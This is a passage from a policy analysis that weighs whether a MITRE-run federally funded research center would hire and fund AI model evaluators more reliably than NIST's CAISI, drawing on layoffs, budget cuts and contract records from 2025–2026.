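The paper points out that top researchers may own shares in private AI companies, which complicates government employment. An FFRDC would not be subject to the criminal law that bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. But an evaluator who owns shares in a developer has the same conflict of interest under any employer. The FFRDC would have to keep that person away from the developer's models, and perhaps its rivals' models too, so the exemption would do little to make the person useful.

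The Young and Cantwell bill could also make a contractor less convenient. Before anyone who is not a federal employee, including a contractor, did AI work under the act, that person and the head of the agency would both have to sign a statement that the person would not perform functions reserved for officials. The agency would send each statement to the White House budget office and to Congress, and its inspector general would audit these arrangements every year. This would be manageable for five visiting fellows but tedious for a laboratory of several hundred people. The requirement covers only work under the act, so Commerce might avoid it by funding a center some other way.

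America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) agrees with NAIL's supporters that federal hiring is burdensome and that pay is uncompetitive for AI jobs, but proposes fixing federal hiring directly. Its proposals include using OPM's existing powers to raise technical salaries, hiring more people outside the normal competitive process, and creating a reserve of specialists who would help the government without leaving their private careers.

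### Staff and money in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that science-related agencies lost almost 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) reports that about 726,000 remained, which makes the loss about 14%. The article's examples, such as the National Science Foundation with a loss of about a third, do not include NIST. But in July 2025 Senator Mazie Hirono introduced a bill to stop formal layoffs at NIST until Congress passed a full-year budget, according to congress.wiki's *Saving NIST’s Workforce Act* (2025). The bill had not advanced five months later.

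The White House asked for $46.8 billion for research and development at civilian agencies in fiscal 2026, down from the $73 billion enacted the year before. Congress kept CAISI's funding flat, but a laboratory that depended on the Commerce Department's research budget would have spent that year preparing for a large cut, whether the government or a contractor employed its staff.

MITRE also notified Virginia on 2 April 2025 that it would lay off 442 people by early June, just under 5% of its workforce according to FFXnow. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project, claimed to have ended 11 MITRE contracts worth $28.5 million. DOGE's figures contained many errors, so the amount is uncertain.

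The canceled contracts were with the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several other agencies. All of these agencies sponsor or co-sponsor a MITRE FFRDC or belong to a department that does. Some of the canceled work was therefore probably FFRDC work, and the long-term relationship between sponsor and center did not protect it. NIST was not among these agencies.

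The cancellations alone do not explain the layoffs, because $28.5 million would pay for only about 100 to 150 people for a year. Peters told Washington Technology, in an interview carried in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), that MITRE was also cutting work it expected to lose. Some of it was consulting that MITRE had drifted into over the years, and he wanted the company to return to running FFRDCs and "hard engineering". An FFRDC that stuck to its mission might have been safer, but he was explaining layoffs to a trade publication and had reason to present them as a choice.

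Revelio Labs' *How many employees does MITRE have?* (2026), an outside estimate, shows MITRE shrinking 15%, from 10,095 employees in 2023 to 8,584 in June 2026. The science agencies shrank by a similar 14%, but in less time. Revelio also counted 545 open MITRE jobs in 2026, more than twice as many as the year before, so MITRE seems to have been able to cut staff and then start hiring again fairly quickly. This helps a sponsor whose needs change, but it is not what people usually mean by stability.

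The clearest warning is the near-lapse in funding for the CVE catalog of software flaws, which MITRE runs with money from CISA. On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum of MITRE told the program's board that the funding would run out the next day. CISA waited until the last moment to extend the contract for 11 months, though the sum was small by federal standards. The contract was Homeland Security's, so the episode is weak evidence about NIST as a sponsor. It does show that a late contract renewal can bring an FFRDC operator close to stopping a critical service.

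The NCF's spending rose in fiscal 2025, and the AI orders followed. But its spending had fallen between 2021 and 2023, when there were no mass federal layoffs to explain the drop, and one-year orders give MITRE little assurance of future work.

Once NIST has fully funded an order, the contractor can keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget. NIST's manufacturing order began on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown that lasted until 12 November. MITRE's staff could have worked through those six weeks, though probably without many of the NIST employees who were supposed to direct them. For a testing center that receives a model three weeks before release, being able to keep working could matter more than the size of the annual budget.

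### How much a small center can show

The NCF is too small to show whether contractor operation would ease hiring and funding at a larger laboratory. It spends nearly $30 million a year, less than a quarter of the Software Engineering Institute's budget.

Hiring would get harder with scale. MITRE can staff a $10 million order by reassigning some of its more than 8,000 employees. But it presumably does not employ several hundred experienced AI evaluators, so it would have to recruit them from the same small pool as AI developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISSI. Some might come from CAISSI itself, which would weaken the office meant to judge the center's work.

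Funding would also become more exposed to cuts. NIST can fit $20 million or $30 million of orders into its existing budget, partly with money from other agencies. It could hardly do that with $130 million, so Congress would have to approve the money openly and could cut it the next year. A large center would also find it harder to absorb a cut, because it would have leases, computing contracts and hundreds of salaries to pay.

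A staff of a few hundred could cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and still have someone free when a model arrives early, which thirty people cannot do. A larger laboratory might also attract specialists who want colleagues in their own field. The NCF's record provides no evidence on either point.

### Evidence that would settle it

NIST could start by publishing, from records it already has, how long each CAISI vacancy since 2024 took to fill, how many candidates turned down an offer, and whether they gave pay as the reason. It should also say how many of its 15 special posts are filled. If CAISI has left several of those posts empty, or if most candidates declined because of the relocation, the politics or the wait, higher pay through a contractor would not address the main hiring problem.

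MITRE could supply the same information for its two AI centers, along with the salaries it charged to the orders. NIST should be able to see many of those salaries in the invoices. The argument that a contractor-run center would ease hiring depends on MITRE paying AI specialists more than the government could, and the salaries would show whether it does.

A small experiment would be better still. CAISSI and MITRE could each advertise the same ten evaluator jobs in the same week, with the same duties and each employer's real pay, and outside experts could rate the applicants without knowing which employer they had applied to. Ten jobs are too few to detect a small difference, but NAIL's supporters claim a large one. If MITRE filled eight with strong candidates in three months and CAISSI filled two, that would be strong evidence that a contractor-run center would ease hiring.

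A useful test of whether a contractor-run center would have steadier funding is to compare planned with actual spending each year, for each MITRE order and for CAISSI, and to count the weeks each went without money. Ten years of figures would cover two changes of administration and several shutdowns. If funding for the MITRE orders varied more than CAISSI's appropriation, supporters of an FFRDC would have to base their argument on hiring alone.
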